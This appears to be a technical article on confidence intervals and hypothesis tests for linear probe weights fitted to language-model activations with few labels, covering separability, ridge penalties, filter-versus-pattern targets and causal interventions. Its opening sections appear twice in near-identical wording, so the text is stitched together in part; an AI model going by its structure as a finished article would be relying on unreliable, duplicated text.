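# Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for linear probe weights when labels are few

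## Why few labels leave a probe's weights uncertain

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. In a language model, the list for one token (a word or piece of a word) usually holds a few thousand numbers and can be treated as a point x in d-dimensional space. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher fits to such points, with the network frozen, to predict a labelled property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. For a yes/no property, the probe computes a score wᵀx + b and predicts "yes" when the score is positive.

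The weight vector w has one entry per activation dimension, so researchers can also use it as a direction in activation space. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of two small language models raised the score along a probe's direction. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, steered a model's output towards or away from a concept by scaling w to unit length and adding multiples of it to the model's activations as it ran. Both uses treat w as an estimate of a concept direction, the vector that the same fit would give with unlimited labels. With few labels, a probe can classify well even when w is very far from that vector.

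### Three ways to fit the weights

Suppose there are n labelled examples. Most probes come from one of three recipes.

- Logistic regression sets the probability of a "yes" to 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀx + b)) and picks the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable.
- Ridge-penalised logistic regression minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². A larger λ gives shorter weights, and it generally turns the direction too. Gao and colleagues try 100 values of λ and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. The same penalty on a squared-error loss gives ridge regression.
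- The difference of class means is the average activation of the "yes" examples minus the average of the "no" examples. It needs no optimiser and has nothing to tune.

### Intervals, p-values and the textbook standard error

A different draw of n examples would have given different weights. A confidence interval is a range that a rule computes from the sample to bracket a target, the specific population quantity being estimated. The rule's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains the target. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and one with 60% coverage is wrong even if it was computed carefully.

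A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The null hypothesis might be that one particular weight is zero in the population. When the null is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 in at most 5% of samples. But if a probe has 4,096 weights and all of them are truly zero, testing each at the 0.05 level still produces about 205 false positives.

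The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples, and the textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For logistic regression, software computes the standard error from the curvature of the likelihood at the fitted weights. Leaving the intercept aside, the standard error of weight j is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀDX)⁻¹, where X is the n × d table of activations, D is the diagonal matrix with entries p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), and p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability for example i.

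This formula assumes that n is far larger than d. Its derivation approximates the likelihood near the true weights with a quadratic, which is accurate only if the whole fitted vector is close to the true one. With inputs of unit variance, each weight has an error variance of order 1/n, so the squared error of the whole vector is of order d/n, which is small at n = 100d but not at n = 2d. The formula also assumes that the matrix XᵀDX is close to its population version. When n is below d, the matrix has rank at most n, so it has no inverse.

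For ordinary least squares with normal noise of constant variance, the textbook intervals are exact whenever n exceeds the number of fitted coefficients, though a yes/no label doesn't have that kind of noise. A ridge penalty makes the matrix invertible, so software can always print a standard error. But the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, and that standard error measures only their spread around the shrunken average. It leaves out the distance from that average to the target.

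The label ratio δ = n/d, the number of labels per dimension, determines which theory fits a probe best. Classical theory describes very large δ, but a probe with 200 labels on 4,096 dimensions has δ ≈ 0.05. Theory for the proportional regime fits such probes better. In this limit, n and d both grow while δ stays fixed, so the estimation error does not vanish. A corrected theory of logistic regression exists in this regime for probes with enough labels per dimension.

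### Random labels that a hyperplane can separate

Data are separable when some hyperplane puts every "yes" on one side and every "no" on the other. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 shows why, in high dimensions, a perfect split of the training examples is not a sign that the network represents the concept.

Suppose n points in d dimensions are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane, and each is labelled by a fair coin toss. The probability that some hyperplane separates the two labels equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. Separation is therefore certain up to n = d + 1, whatever the labels are. Because the expected number of heads is (n − 1)/2, the probability of separation drops abruptly from near one to near zero as n passes about 2d. For d = 4,096, this threshold is about 8,192 labels, and the normal approximation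 gives a probability of 98% at 8,000 random labels and about 1% at 8,400.

A probe on 4,096 dimensions can reach 100% training accuracy on 200 labels assigned by coin flip. Labels that carry signal stay separable up to a larger number of labels than random ones do.

Unpenalised logistic regression also fails on separable data. If w and b separate the examples, doubling both raises the fitted probability of every correct label, so the loss falls. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, so no finite weights minimise it. The software eventually stops and returns the weights it has reached. By then the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the entries of D are close to zero and the standard errors are very large.

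This is the usual situation in practice. Gao and colleagues standardised the activations of 28 layers on six datasets of human-written text and tried to separate each training set with a linear support vector machine under very weak regularisation. They reached zero training error in 152 of 168 cases. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers on a dataset of factual claims to all 28 on one of sarcastic headlines. A perceptron, a simpler algorithm for the same job, separated 144 of the 168. Some fits gave convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic and not a certificate. But failed convergence would tend to hide separability, so if anything I expect the true count to be higher.

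## Why few labels leave a probe's weights uncertain

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. In a language model, the list for one token (a word or piece of a word) usually holds a few thousand numbers, and we can treat it as a point x in a space of d dimensions. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher fits to these points, with the network frozen, to predict a labelled property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. For a yes/no property, the probe computes a score wᵀx + b and predicts "yes" when the score is positive.

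The weight vector w has one entry per activation dimension, so researchers can use it as a direction in activation space. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which internal features of two small language models raised the score along a probe's direction. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, scaled w to unit length and added multiples of it to a model's activations while the model was running. This technique, called steering, pushes the output towards or away from a concept. Both uses treat w as an estimate of a concept direction, the vector that the same fit would give with unlimited labels. With few labels, w can be very far from that vector even when the probe classifies well.

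### Three ways to fit the weights

Suppose there are n labelled examples. Most probes come from one of three recipes.

- Logistic regression sets the probability of a "yes" to 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀx + b)) and picks the w and b under which the observed labels are most probable.
- Ridge-penalised logistic regression minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². A larger λ gives shorter weights, and it generally turns the direction too. Gao and colleagues try 100 values of λ and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. The same penalty on a squared-error loss gives ridge regression.
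- The difference of class means is the average activation of the "yes" examples minus the average of the "no" examples. It needs no optimiser and has nothing to tune.

### Intervals, p-values and the textbook standard error

A different draw of n examples would have given different weights. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a rule meant to capture a target, the population value of interest. The rule's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the range contains the target. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and if its true coverage is 60%, the interval is wrong even if it was computed carefully.

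A p-value is the probability, if a null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The null hypothesis might be that one particular weight is zero in the population. When the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 in at most 5% of samples. But if a probe has 4,096 weights and all of them are zero in the population, testing each at the 0.05 level can still wrongly flag up to about 205 on average.

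The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples, and the textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For logistic regression, software computes the standard error from the curvature of the likelihood at the fitted weights. Ignoring the intercept, the standard error of weight j is the square root of the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀDX)⁻¹. Here X is the n × d table of activations, and D is the diagonal matrix with entries p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability for example i.

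This formula assumes that n is far larger than d. Its derivation approximates the likelihood near the true weights with a quadratic, which is accurate only if the whole fitted vector is close to the true one. With inputs of unit variance, each weight has an error variance of order 1/n, so the squared error of the whole vector is of order d/n, which is small at n = 100d but not at n = 2d. The derivation also assumes that the matrix XᵀDX is close to its population version. When n is below d, this matrix has rank at most n and therefore has no inverse.

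If the noise is normal with constant variance, the textbook intervals for ordinary least squares are exact as soon as n exceeds the number of fitted coefficients, but yes/no labels don't have that kind of noise. A ridge penalty makes the matrix invertible, so software can always print a standard error. But the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero, and the standard error measures only their spread around the shrunken average, not the distance from that average to the target.

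Which theory fits a probe depends on its label ratio δ = n/d, where n is the number of labels and d is the number of dimensions. Classical theory describes very large δ, but a probe with 200 labels on 4,096 dimensions has δ ≈ 0.05. Theory for the proportional regime suits such a probe better. In this limit, n and d both grow while δ stays fixed, so the estimation error never averages away. A corrected theory of logistic regression exists in this regime for probes with enough labels per dimension.

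### Random labels that a hyperplane can separate

Data are separable when some hyperplane puts every "yes" on one side and every "no" on the other. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem shows why, in high dimensions, a perfect split of the training examples is not a sign that the network represents the concept.

If n points in d dimensions are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane, then a hyperplane can separate any labelling of them when n is at most d + 1. For larger n, if each label is set by a fair coin, the probability that some hyperplane separates the labels equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses. The expected number of heads is (n − 1)/2, so this probability falls abruptly from near one to near zero as n passes about 2d. For d = 4,096 the threshold is about 8,192 labels. The probability of a perfect fit, calculated with the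 normal approximation, is 98% at 8,000 random labels and about 1% at 8,400.

A linear probe trained on 200 labeled examples in 4,096 dimensions can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random. Labels that carry signal remain linearly separable at even larger sample sizes.

Unpenalised logistic regression also fails on separable data, because no finite weights minimise its loss. If w and b separate the examples, doubling both moves every example further onto the correct side and lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the weights grow. The software eventually stops and returns the weights it has reached. By then the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the entries of D are close to zero and the standard errors are very large.

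In practice, training sets usually seem to be linearly separable. Gao and colleagues standardised the activations of 28 layers on six datasets of human-written text and tried to separate each training set with a linear support vector machine under very weak regularisation. They reached zero training error in 152 of 168 cases. The number of separable layers ranged from 22 on a dataset of factual claims to all 28 on one about sarcasm. They call the count a diagnostic because some of the fits gave convergence warnings. But a hyperplane that makes no training errors proves separability even if the solver did not converge, so failed convergence could only have made the count too low.

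### A worked example

The difference of class means is simple enough to work through by hand. Everything here is arithmetic on an idealised model, not a measurement.

Suppose the "yes" activations scatter around one centre and the "no" activations around another, with the centres a distance Δ = 3σ apart. The noise is isotropic, with an independent normal distribution of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, and each class has 100 examples.

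Each coordinate of a class average has error variance σ²/100, so each coordinate of the difference has error variance 2σ²/100. Summed over 4,096 coordinates, the error has squared length

2dσ²/100 = 81.92σ²,

while the true difference has squared length Δ² = 9σ². A random error in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the two squared lengths add. The squared cosine between the fitted and the true direction is about

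Δ²/(Δ² + 2dσ²/100) = 9/90.92 = 0.099,

which gives a cosine of 0.31, or an angle of 72 degrees. About nine tenths of the squared length of w is noise. Weight by weight it looks just as bad: the true entries have a typical size of 3σ/64 = 0.047σ, and the error in each has standard deviation 0.141σ, three times as much.

Projecting new examples onto the fitted direction leaves noise with standard deviation σ, as along any direction, but shrinks the gap between the classes to Δ times the cosine. With the cut-off half-way between the classes, the true direction would classify Φ(1.5) = 93% of new examples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted direction would classify Φ(1.5 × 0.31), or about 68%, correctly. It would make essentially no mistakes on the 200 training examples, because each one contributed to the averages and so shifted w towards itself.

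In terms of all n = 200 labels, the squared cosine in the example is Δ²/(Δ² + 4σ²/δ), where δ is the ratio of labels to dimensions. The number of labels and the number of dimensions affect it only through δ. The formula also shows that accuracy and direction improve at different rates.

| Separation Δ | Examples per class | δ | Cosine with the truth | Test accuracy | Accuracy of the true direction |
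|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 100 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 68% | 93% |
| 3σ | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 86% | 93% |
| 3σ | 4,000 | 1.95 | 0.90 | 91% | 93% |
| 6σ | 100 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 95% | 99.9% |

The last row is the most worrying because a probe with 95% test accuracy looks well trained, yet about 70% of the squared length of its weight vector is noise. Real activations are not isotropic, and the exact numbers depend on the shape of the noise, but small errors still add up over thousands of coordinates.

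In the first row's setting, two probes fitted to fresh samples would have a cosine of only about 0.10 with each other even though they estimate the same concept, so small cosines between probes are hard to interpret. Palit and colleagues trained probes for four concepts, projected each direction away from the preceding ones, and reported a largest remaining cosine of 0.069, which they attributed to the model's geometry. But the projection forces cosines towards zero by design, and noisy weights would tend to give small cosines even without it.

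### How accurate probes are with few labels

Two papers measured how far a small number of labels goes, and on accuracy the news is good.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets, on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each dataset consists of minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. They probed 20 base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten label counts from 32 to a million, with three random draws at each count. They scored every probe on 36,000 test examples by 1 − AUROC, the probability that a random negative example scores higher than a random positive one, so 0.5 is chance. One of their two probe designs is a ridge-penalised logistic probe on the last token of the prompt, at a single layer.

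Wu and Wei fitted a curve to each model's error on the truth task and used it to estimate how many labels the probe needs for its error to fall halfway from chance to the lowest achievable with that model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the last-token probe needs fewer labels to reach this point on larger models, even though it has more weights. The label ratios in the last column are calculated from the table's other figures.

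| Model | Probe weights (d) | Labels to the half-way point | δ at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 2.0 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 395 | 0.26 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 127 | 0.06 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 0.03 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 65 | 0.013 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 63 | 0.012 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 0.002 |

The estimate of 15 labels for the largest model comes from the fitted curve and is below the 32 labels that Wu and Wei tried. The trend holds without that row. A 7B model gets halfway with one label for every 36 weights.

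Performance at the half-way point is still modest. On another 7B model, OLMo-3, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.21 with 1,000 labels to 0.11 with a million. The smaller probe also does better when labels are few. Wu and Wei's other design reads every layer at every token and has 655,360 weights on the 72B model. With 32 labels, its AUROC on that model was 0.28 lower than the last-token probe's, and it did better only from 10,000 labels on.

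Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a more imbalanced case, with one to ten examples of the behaviour of interest and many ordinary ones. They trained spam probes on Gemma-2-9b with 1,750 negative emails and honesty probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 340 negative examples, over ten random seeds, and compared them with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Test sets were balanced. Averaged over the five best probe types, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 and 0.007.

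Synthetic positives from another language model also helped on spam. Doubling the positives this way added 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the real ones, but expanding them ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. When the spam probes were applied to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives, but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

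The mean-difference model suggests that extra negatives can improve the weights only up to a limit. With m positives and m negatives, the squared error of w is 2dσ²/m. With unlimited negatives it falls to dσ²/m, because the positive average is still as noisy as before. Extra negatives can therefore at most halve the squared error, which is the same reduction as doubling m. With five positives, Δ = 3σ and d = 4,096, using the 1,750 negatives instead of five would raise the calculated cosine from 0.07 to 0.10.

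### Why accuracy does not settle the weights

Both papers measure how accurately probes classify, and an error bar on w can't be calculated from those accuracies. Wu and Wei report 90% intervals for the constants of their scaling laws, not for w, and these intervals reflect only the variation between three random draws.

A classifier can separate the two groups of scores even when its weights are only partly aligned with the true direction. If the lowest reachable error is 0.10, a probe at Wu and Wei's half-way point has an error of 0.30. In the isotropic model, that error corresponds to a cosine of 0.41 with the true direction (calculated here). The probe has made half the achievable improvement over chance, but five sixths of the squared length of w is still noise.

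A probe can also be accurate because it detects the wrong property. On the 14 public safety datasets that Wu and Wei checked, a classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. With 32 labels, the all-layer probe reached at least 0.90 on half of them. Such a probe may be detecting vocabulary, in which case a tight interval around its weights would only show that the vocabulary direction was estimated precisely.

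Gao and colleagues came closest to directly comparing accuracy with stability of direction, measuring both for several estimators. To measure stability, they dropped a random 20% of the training data twenty times, refitted each time, and averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions. They did this for 18 combinations of model and dataset. The two criteria ranked the methods differently. The tuned ridge probe was 7.15 percentage points more accurate than the difference of class means, averaged over layers in a larger set of 36 combinations, but the difference of means gave a more stable direction. xRFM, a more complex nonlinear method, was as accurate as the ridge probe (81.9% for both) but less stable. Tuning the penalty λ improved both accuracy and stability, with a median stability of 0.90 for a tuned λ and 0.81 for a fixed one.

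These stability scores can make the weights look more certain than they are, because any two refits share most of their examples and therefore most of their noise. In the worked example, where the cosine to the truth is only 0.31, the same procedure would give a stability of about 0.82 (arithmetic).

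## Choosing what the interval is about

Collecting more labels reduces the noise in a probe's weights, but different ways of fitting the probe converge on different vectors. A confidence interval for "the probe's weights" therefore has to specify which vector it is for. There are three main candidates.

- The best logistic predictor is the w that, with its intercept, minimises the average logistic loss over the whole population of inputs. Unpenalised logistic regression estimates it.
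- The discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the "yes" and "no" inputs and Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class. Least squares on labels coded 0 and 1 estimates it, up to its length.
- The mean difference is μ₁ − μ₀.

If the activations x in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the log-odds of a "yes" are exactly linear in x, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. The best logistic predictor then has the same direction as the discriminant. The mean difference μ₁ − μ₀ points the same way only in special cases, such as isotropic noise.

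### Weights that read a signal and patterns that express it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a two-dimensional example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The second activation, x₂, has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot predict the label on its own.

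The mean difference is (3, 0). The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so the discriminant direction is

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 = (7.1, 14.3).

The useless activation gets twice the weight of the useful one, and the two vectors are 63 degrees apart. This happens because x₂ tends to fall when the noise in x₁ rises, so adding 2x₂ to x₁ cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 while leaving the gap between the classes at 3. The best achievable accuracy therefore rises from 93% to 99% (calculated here).

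Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the mean difference a pattern. The filter is the recipe for reading the signal out of the activations, and the pattern describes how much each activation changes with the signal. They also show how to get from one to the other. For a single score wᵀx, the pattern is

a = Σₓw / Var(wᵀx),

where Σₓ is the covariance of the activations with both classes pooled. In the example, Σₓ(1, 2) = (2.67, 0), which has no component on x₂. With yes/no labels, the least-squares pattern is simply the difference of class means, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, point out.

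A statistically significant weight does not show that its channel expresses the signal. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 examples each, about 16 labels per dimension. The unpenalised weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern, and ridge-penalised logistic weights reached 0.76, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Every filter had large weights in a region with no signal, and these weights were so stable across datasets that a test would have found them significant. That result would have been correct, because those channels help prediction by cancelling noise even though they do not express the signal.

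The gap is large in language models too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares filters and patterns for 150 probes on two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas the pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.022 between the mean difference and a covariance-corrected version of it on Llama-3.1-8B. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012. The mean difference and its corrected version still both separated the classes cleanly. Some of this disagreement must be estimation noise, but we can't tell how much from these cosines.

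The right vector depends on the use. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, into images and compared probe directions with the resulting change in activations. The mean difference aligned better with this change at all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, on all three datasets, but a support vector machine's weights separated the classes better. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the change in activations is also a difference of activations.

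### A ridge penalty moves the target

A ridge penalty produces a family of targets between the discriminant direction and the mean difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies this family, (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In the two-dimensional example, the direction is proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). It is (1, 2) at λ = 0, (1, 1) at λ = 0.15 and (5, 1) at λ = 1.35, and it approaches the mean difference as λ grows. Ridge regression on 0/1 labels gives exactly these directions if it minimises half the average squared error plus (λ/2)‖w‖².

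A confidence interval for a ridge probe's weights can target either the vector that the same penalty λ would give with unlimited labels or the unpenalised vector. The first target depends on λ, so tuning λ for accuracy also changes what the interval is about. An interval for the unpenalised vector has to correct for the penalty's bias.

### Coordinates, contrasts, direction and length

After choosing the vector, we can still ask several questions about it. The values below are for the example's logistic weights, (7.1, 14.3).

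| Target | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, w₂ | 14.3 | Change in the log-odds when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays fixed |
| A contrast, aᵀw, with a = (1, −1) | −7.1 | Change in the log-odds when the activations move by a |
| The direction, w/‖w‖ | (0.45, 0.89) | Where the score rises fastest |
| The length, ‖w‖ | 16.0 | How much the log-odds rise per unit moved in that direction |

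A contrast is the inner product of w with a direction a that the researcher fixes before seeing the labels. It is a single number however large d is, and existing methods can give a confidence interval for it even when there are fewer labels than dimensions. A coordinate of w is the special case in which a lies along one axis.

The direction of the weight vector has d − 1 free parameters, so claims about it are usually about its alignment with another direction. Steering with a unit vector uses only the direction. The weight vector's length matters for calibrated probabilities, but it depends on the units of the activations. The signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true linear score across inputs, is a similar measure that doesn't depend on those units.

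A confidence interval for a single probe weight is useful only if that weight's axis is meaningful. In a transformer's MLP blocks, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. Mixing two neurons' inputs before that step would change what the network computes, so each neuron has a natural axis.

Most of the residual stream's axes have no such role. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to, and researchers usually fit language-model probes there. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes how attention and the final output layer read from it through linear maps. If an engineer rotated everything that the layers write to the stream and undid the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the network would compute the same function, but every coordinate of the probe's weights would change. Lengths would stay the same,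 as would contrasts and cosines, as long as both vectors rotate together.

This symmetry is only approximate. Some normalisation layers subtract the average across coordinates, and common optimisers scale each coordinate's updates separately, so a few coordinates can end up unusual. But an interval for the weight on a single residual stream coordinate is useful only if there is a specific reason to care about that coordinate.

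Units need the same care, because rescaling the activations changes the weights. If the activations along one axis grow by a factor of 1,000, the unpenalised logistic weight on that axis shrinks by the same factor, while the mean difference grows by that factor. Software that standardises the activations first returns weights in standardised units, and dividing each weight by its activation's standard deviation converts it to the original units. With a ridge penalty, standardising also changes the target itself, because it changes how strongly the penalty affects each axis.

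### When the logistic model is wrong

Real labels rarely follow the logistic curve exactly. If the classes overlap in the population, a best logistic predictor still exists: the weight vector whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by average log loss. However, its entries are no longer exact changes in log-odds.

Part of the usual interpretation still holds under a weaker assumption, the single-index model, in which the probability of a "yes" is g(βᵀx) for some unknown link function g. We can often learn the direction of β without knowing g, but not its length, because doubling β and stretching g to match gives the same probabilities.

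*Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) traces the least-squares version of this result to David Brillinger's work of 1983. If x is Gaussian with covariance Σₓ, an identity due to Charles Stein gives, for smooth g,

Cov(x, y) = E[g′(βᵀx)] Σₓβ.

Least squares multiplies this covariance by Σₓ⁻¹, so its target is cβ, with c = E[g′(βᵀx)]. The unknown link g affects only c. If annotators flip 10% of the labels at random, the link becomes 0.1 + 0.8g, and the least-squares target shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction.

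The argument fails if c is zero. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, note that the method works whenever g(βᵀx) and βᵀx are correlated, which is always true if g is monotone and not constant. If a concept is most likely to be present at middling scores, this correlation can be zero, and a linear probe may then fail to detect the concept.

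In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), Li and Duan extended the result to convex losses in general, including the logistic loss. They assume that the average loss has a proper minimum and that the average of any other projection of x, given βᵀx, is a linear function of βᵀx. Once βᵀx is known, the rest of x is irrelevant to the label, so replacing the score wᵀx by its average given βᵀx cannot raise the expected loss. Under the second assumption, that average is a multiple of βᵀx plus a constant, so some w parallel to β minimizes the expected loss.

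All elliptically symmetric inputs, including Gaussian ones, satisfy the assumption. Two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance also satisfy it, although their pooled distribution is not Gaussian. But the assumption can fail badly even in two dimensions.

Suppose the activations (x₁, x₂) take the values (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1) equally often, with "yes" probabilities of 1/2, 9/10 and 81/82. The odds are 1, 9 and 81, so they rise ninefold with each step in x₁, and the logistic weights are exactly (ln 9, 0). Least squares fits the probabilities themselves, which rise by 0.4 and then by only 0.088. Its weights are (0.088, 0.312), which point 74 degrees away from the logistic weights. The mean difference is proportional to (1, 0.61), so all three candidate targets differ. The assumption fails here because x₂ does not change linearly with x₁: it goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 as x₁ rises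 from 0 to 2.

Language-model activations can cluster by topic and format, so the assumption that they are Gaussian may not hold. In *Scaled Least Squares Estimator for GLMs in Large-Scale Problems*, Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker show that the coefficients of models such as logistic regression are approximately proportional to the least-squares coefficients for random inputs that need not be Gaussian. However, their setting has far more examples than dimensions.

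Inference is safer for questions that don't depend on the length of the weight vector. Li and Duan show that, with elliptical inputs, a test of whether a coordinate or contrast is zero stays valid under the wrong link if the test statistic is rescaled. An interval for the length has no such guarantee. Their theory assumes many labels per dimension. *High-Dimensional Single-Index Models* (2024) credits Pierre Bellec's 2022 work with showing that estimators can be asymptotically normal under the wrong link when n and d are of similar size.

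### The population of inputs

Every target so far is an average over some population of inputs, and changing the population can change the target. "The truth direction at layer 14" is incomplete until the researcher specifies the statements, their languages and formats, and the token position. If the logistic model is exactly right, changing the mix of inputs doesn't change the best logistic predictor, as long as the label probabilities given x stay the same. If the model is only an approximation, the best fit depends on which inputs are common. The mean difference generally changes in both cases.

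The population also affects how precisely a given number of labels determines the direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured the agreement between directions fitted to separate parts of the data. For one model, the agreement between mean differences was 0.79 in English, 0.61 in Hausa and 0.21 in Yoruba. For probe weights, it was 0.33, 0.11 and 0.12. The comparison favours the mean difference because it used the layers where mean differences agreed best on other topics. Still, an error bar computed on English text would be a poor guide to the uncertainty in the Yoruba direction.

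Standard intervals also assume independent draws from the stated population. A thousand tokens from 50 documents are not a thousand independent examples if the claim is about new documents.

### Predictive and causal claims

All three vectors describe how activations and labels are related, but none shows that the network uses the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while picking out different directions, and that finding the one the model uses requires intervening on the activations.

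Experiments confirm that the features that contribute to a probe's score can differ from those that contribute to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues removed features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next token. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the generated token never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

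*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's weights.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested whether the fitting method itself contributes to this problem by comparing least-squares and ridge probes on two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer of width 64, trained on sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model, for which the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. The second was Llama-2-7B, where the probes predicted people's birth years from 4,096 activations on each of 8,000 prompts (δ ≈ 2).

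On Llama, they took the activation for one person and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the second person's. On the small transformer, they shifted the activations so that the probe would output a chosen belief about the hidden state, and checked the next-token probabilities. For comparison, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a direction from the results of interventions, regardless of how well that direction predicts the label.

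| Network | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
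| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Least squares predicted best on both networks, but intervening along its directions had almost no effect. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the space spanned by the 100 principal components with the most least-squares weight, and it found no direction that changed the output.

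The explanation lies in how regression divides its weight among principal components, the uncorrelated axes of the activations. On a component with variance σᵥ², the weight is

Cov(v, f)/(σᵥ² + λ),

where Cov(v, f) is the sample covariance between that component and the target f. Even an irrelevant component has a chance covariance of about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. With λ = 0, its weight is therefore about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as the component gets quieter.

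With 8,000 prompts and σ_f = 1, an irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 gets a typical weight of 1.1, compared with 0.001 for one with standard deviation 10 (calculated here). The best ridge penalty on Llama was 10,000 on the summed loss, or λ = 1.25 in the convention used here. This penalty cuts the low-variance component's weight to about 0.0001 and barely changes the high-variance component's weight.

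Checking accuracy on new data only sometimes catches this problem. On Llama, with an 80/20 split, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's error went from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though the least-squares direction had no effect.

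The main experiment on the small transformer used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, each weighted by its probability. There was no sampling error for that population, so a confidence interval for the least-squares weights would have had zero width, even though the network does not use the direction they define.

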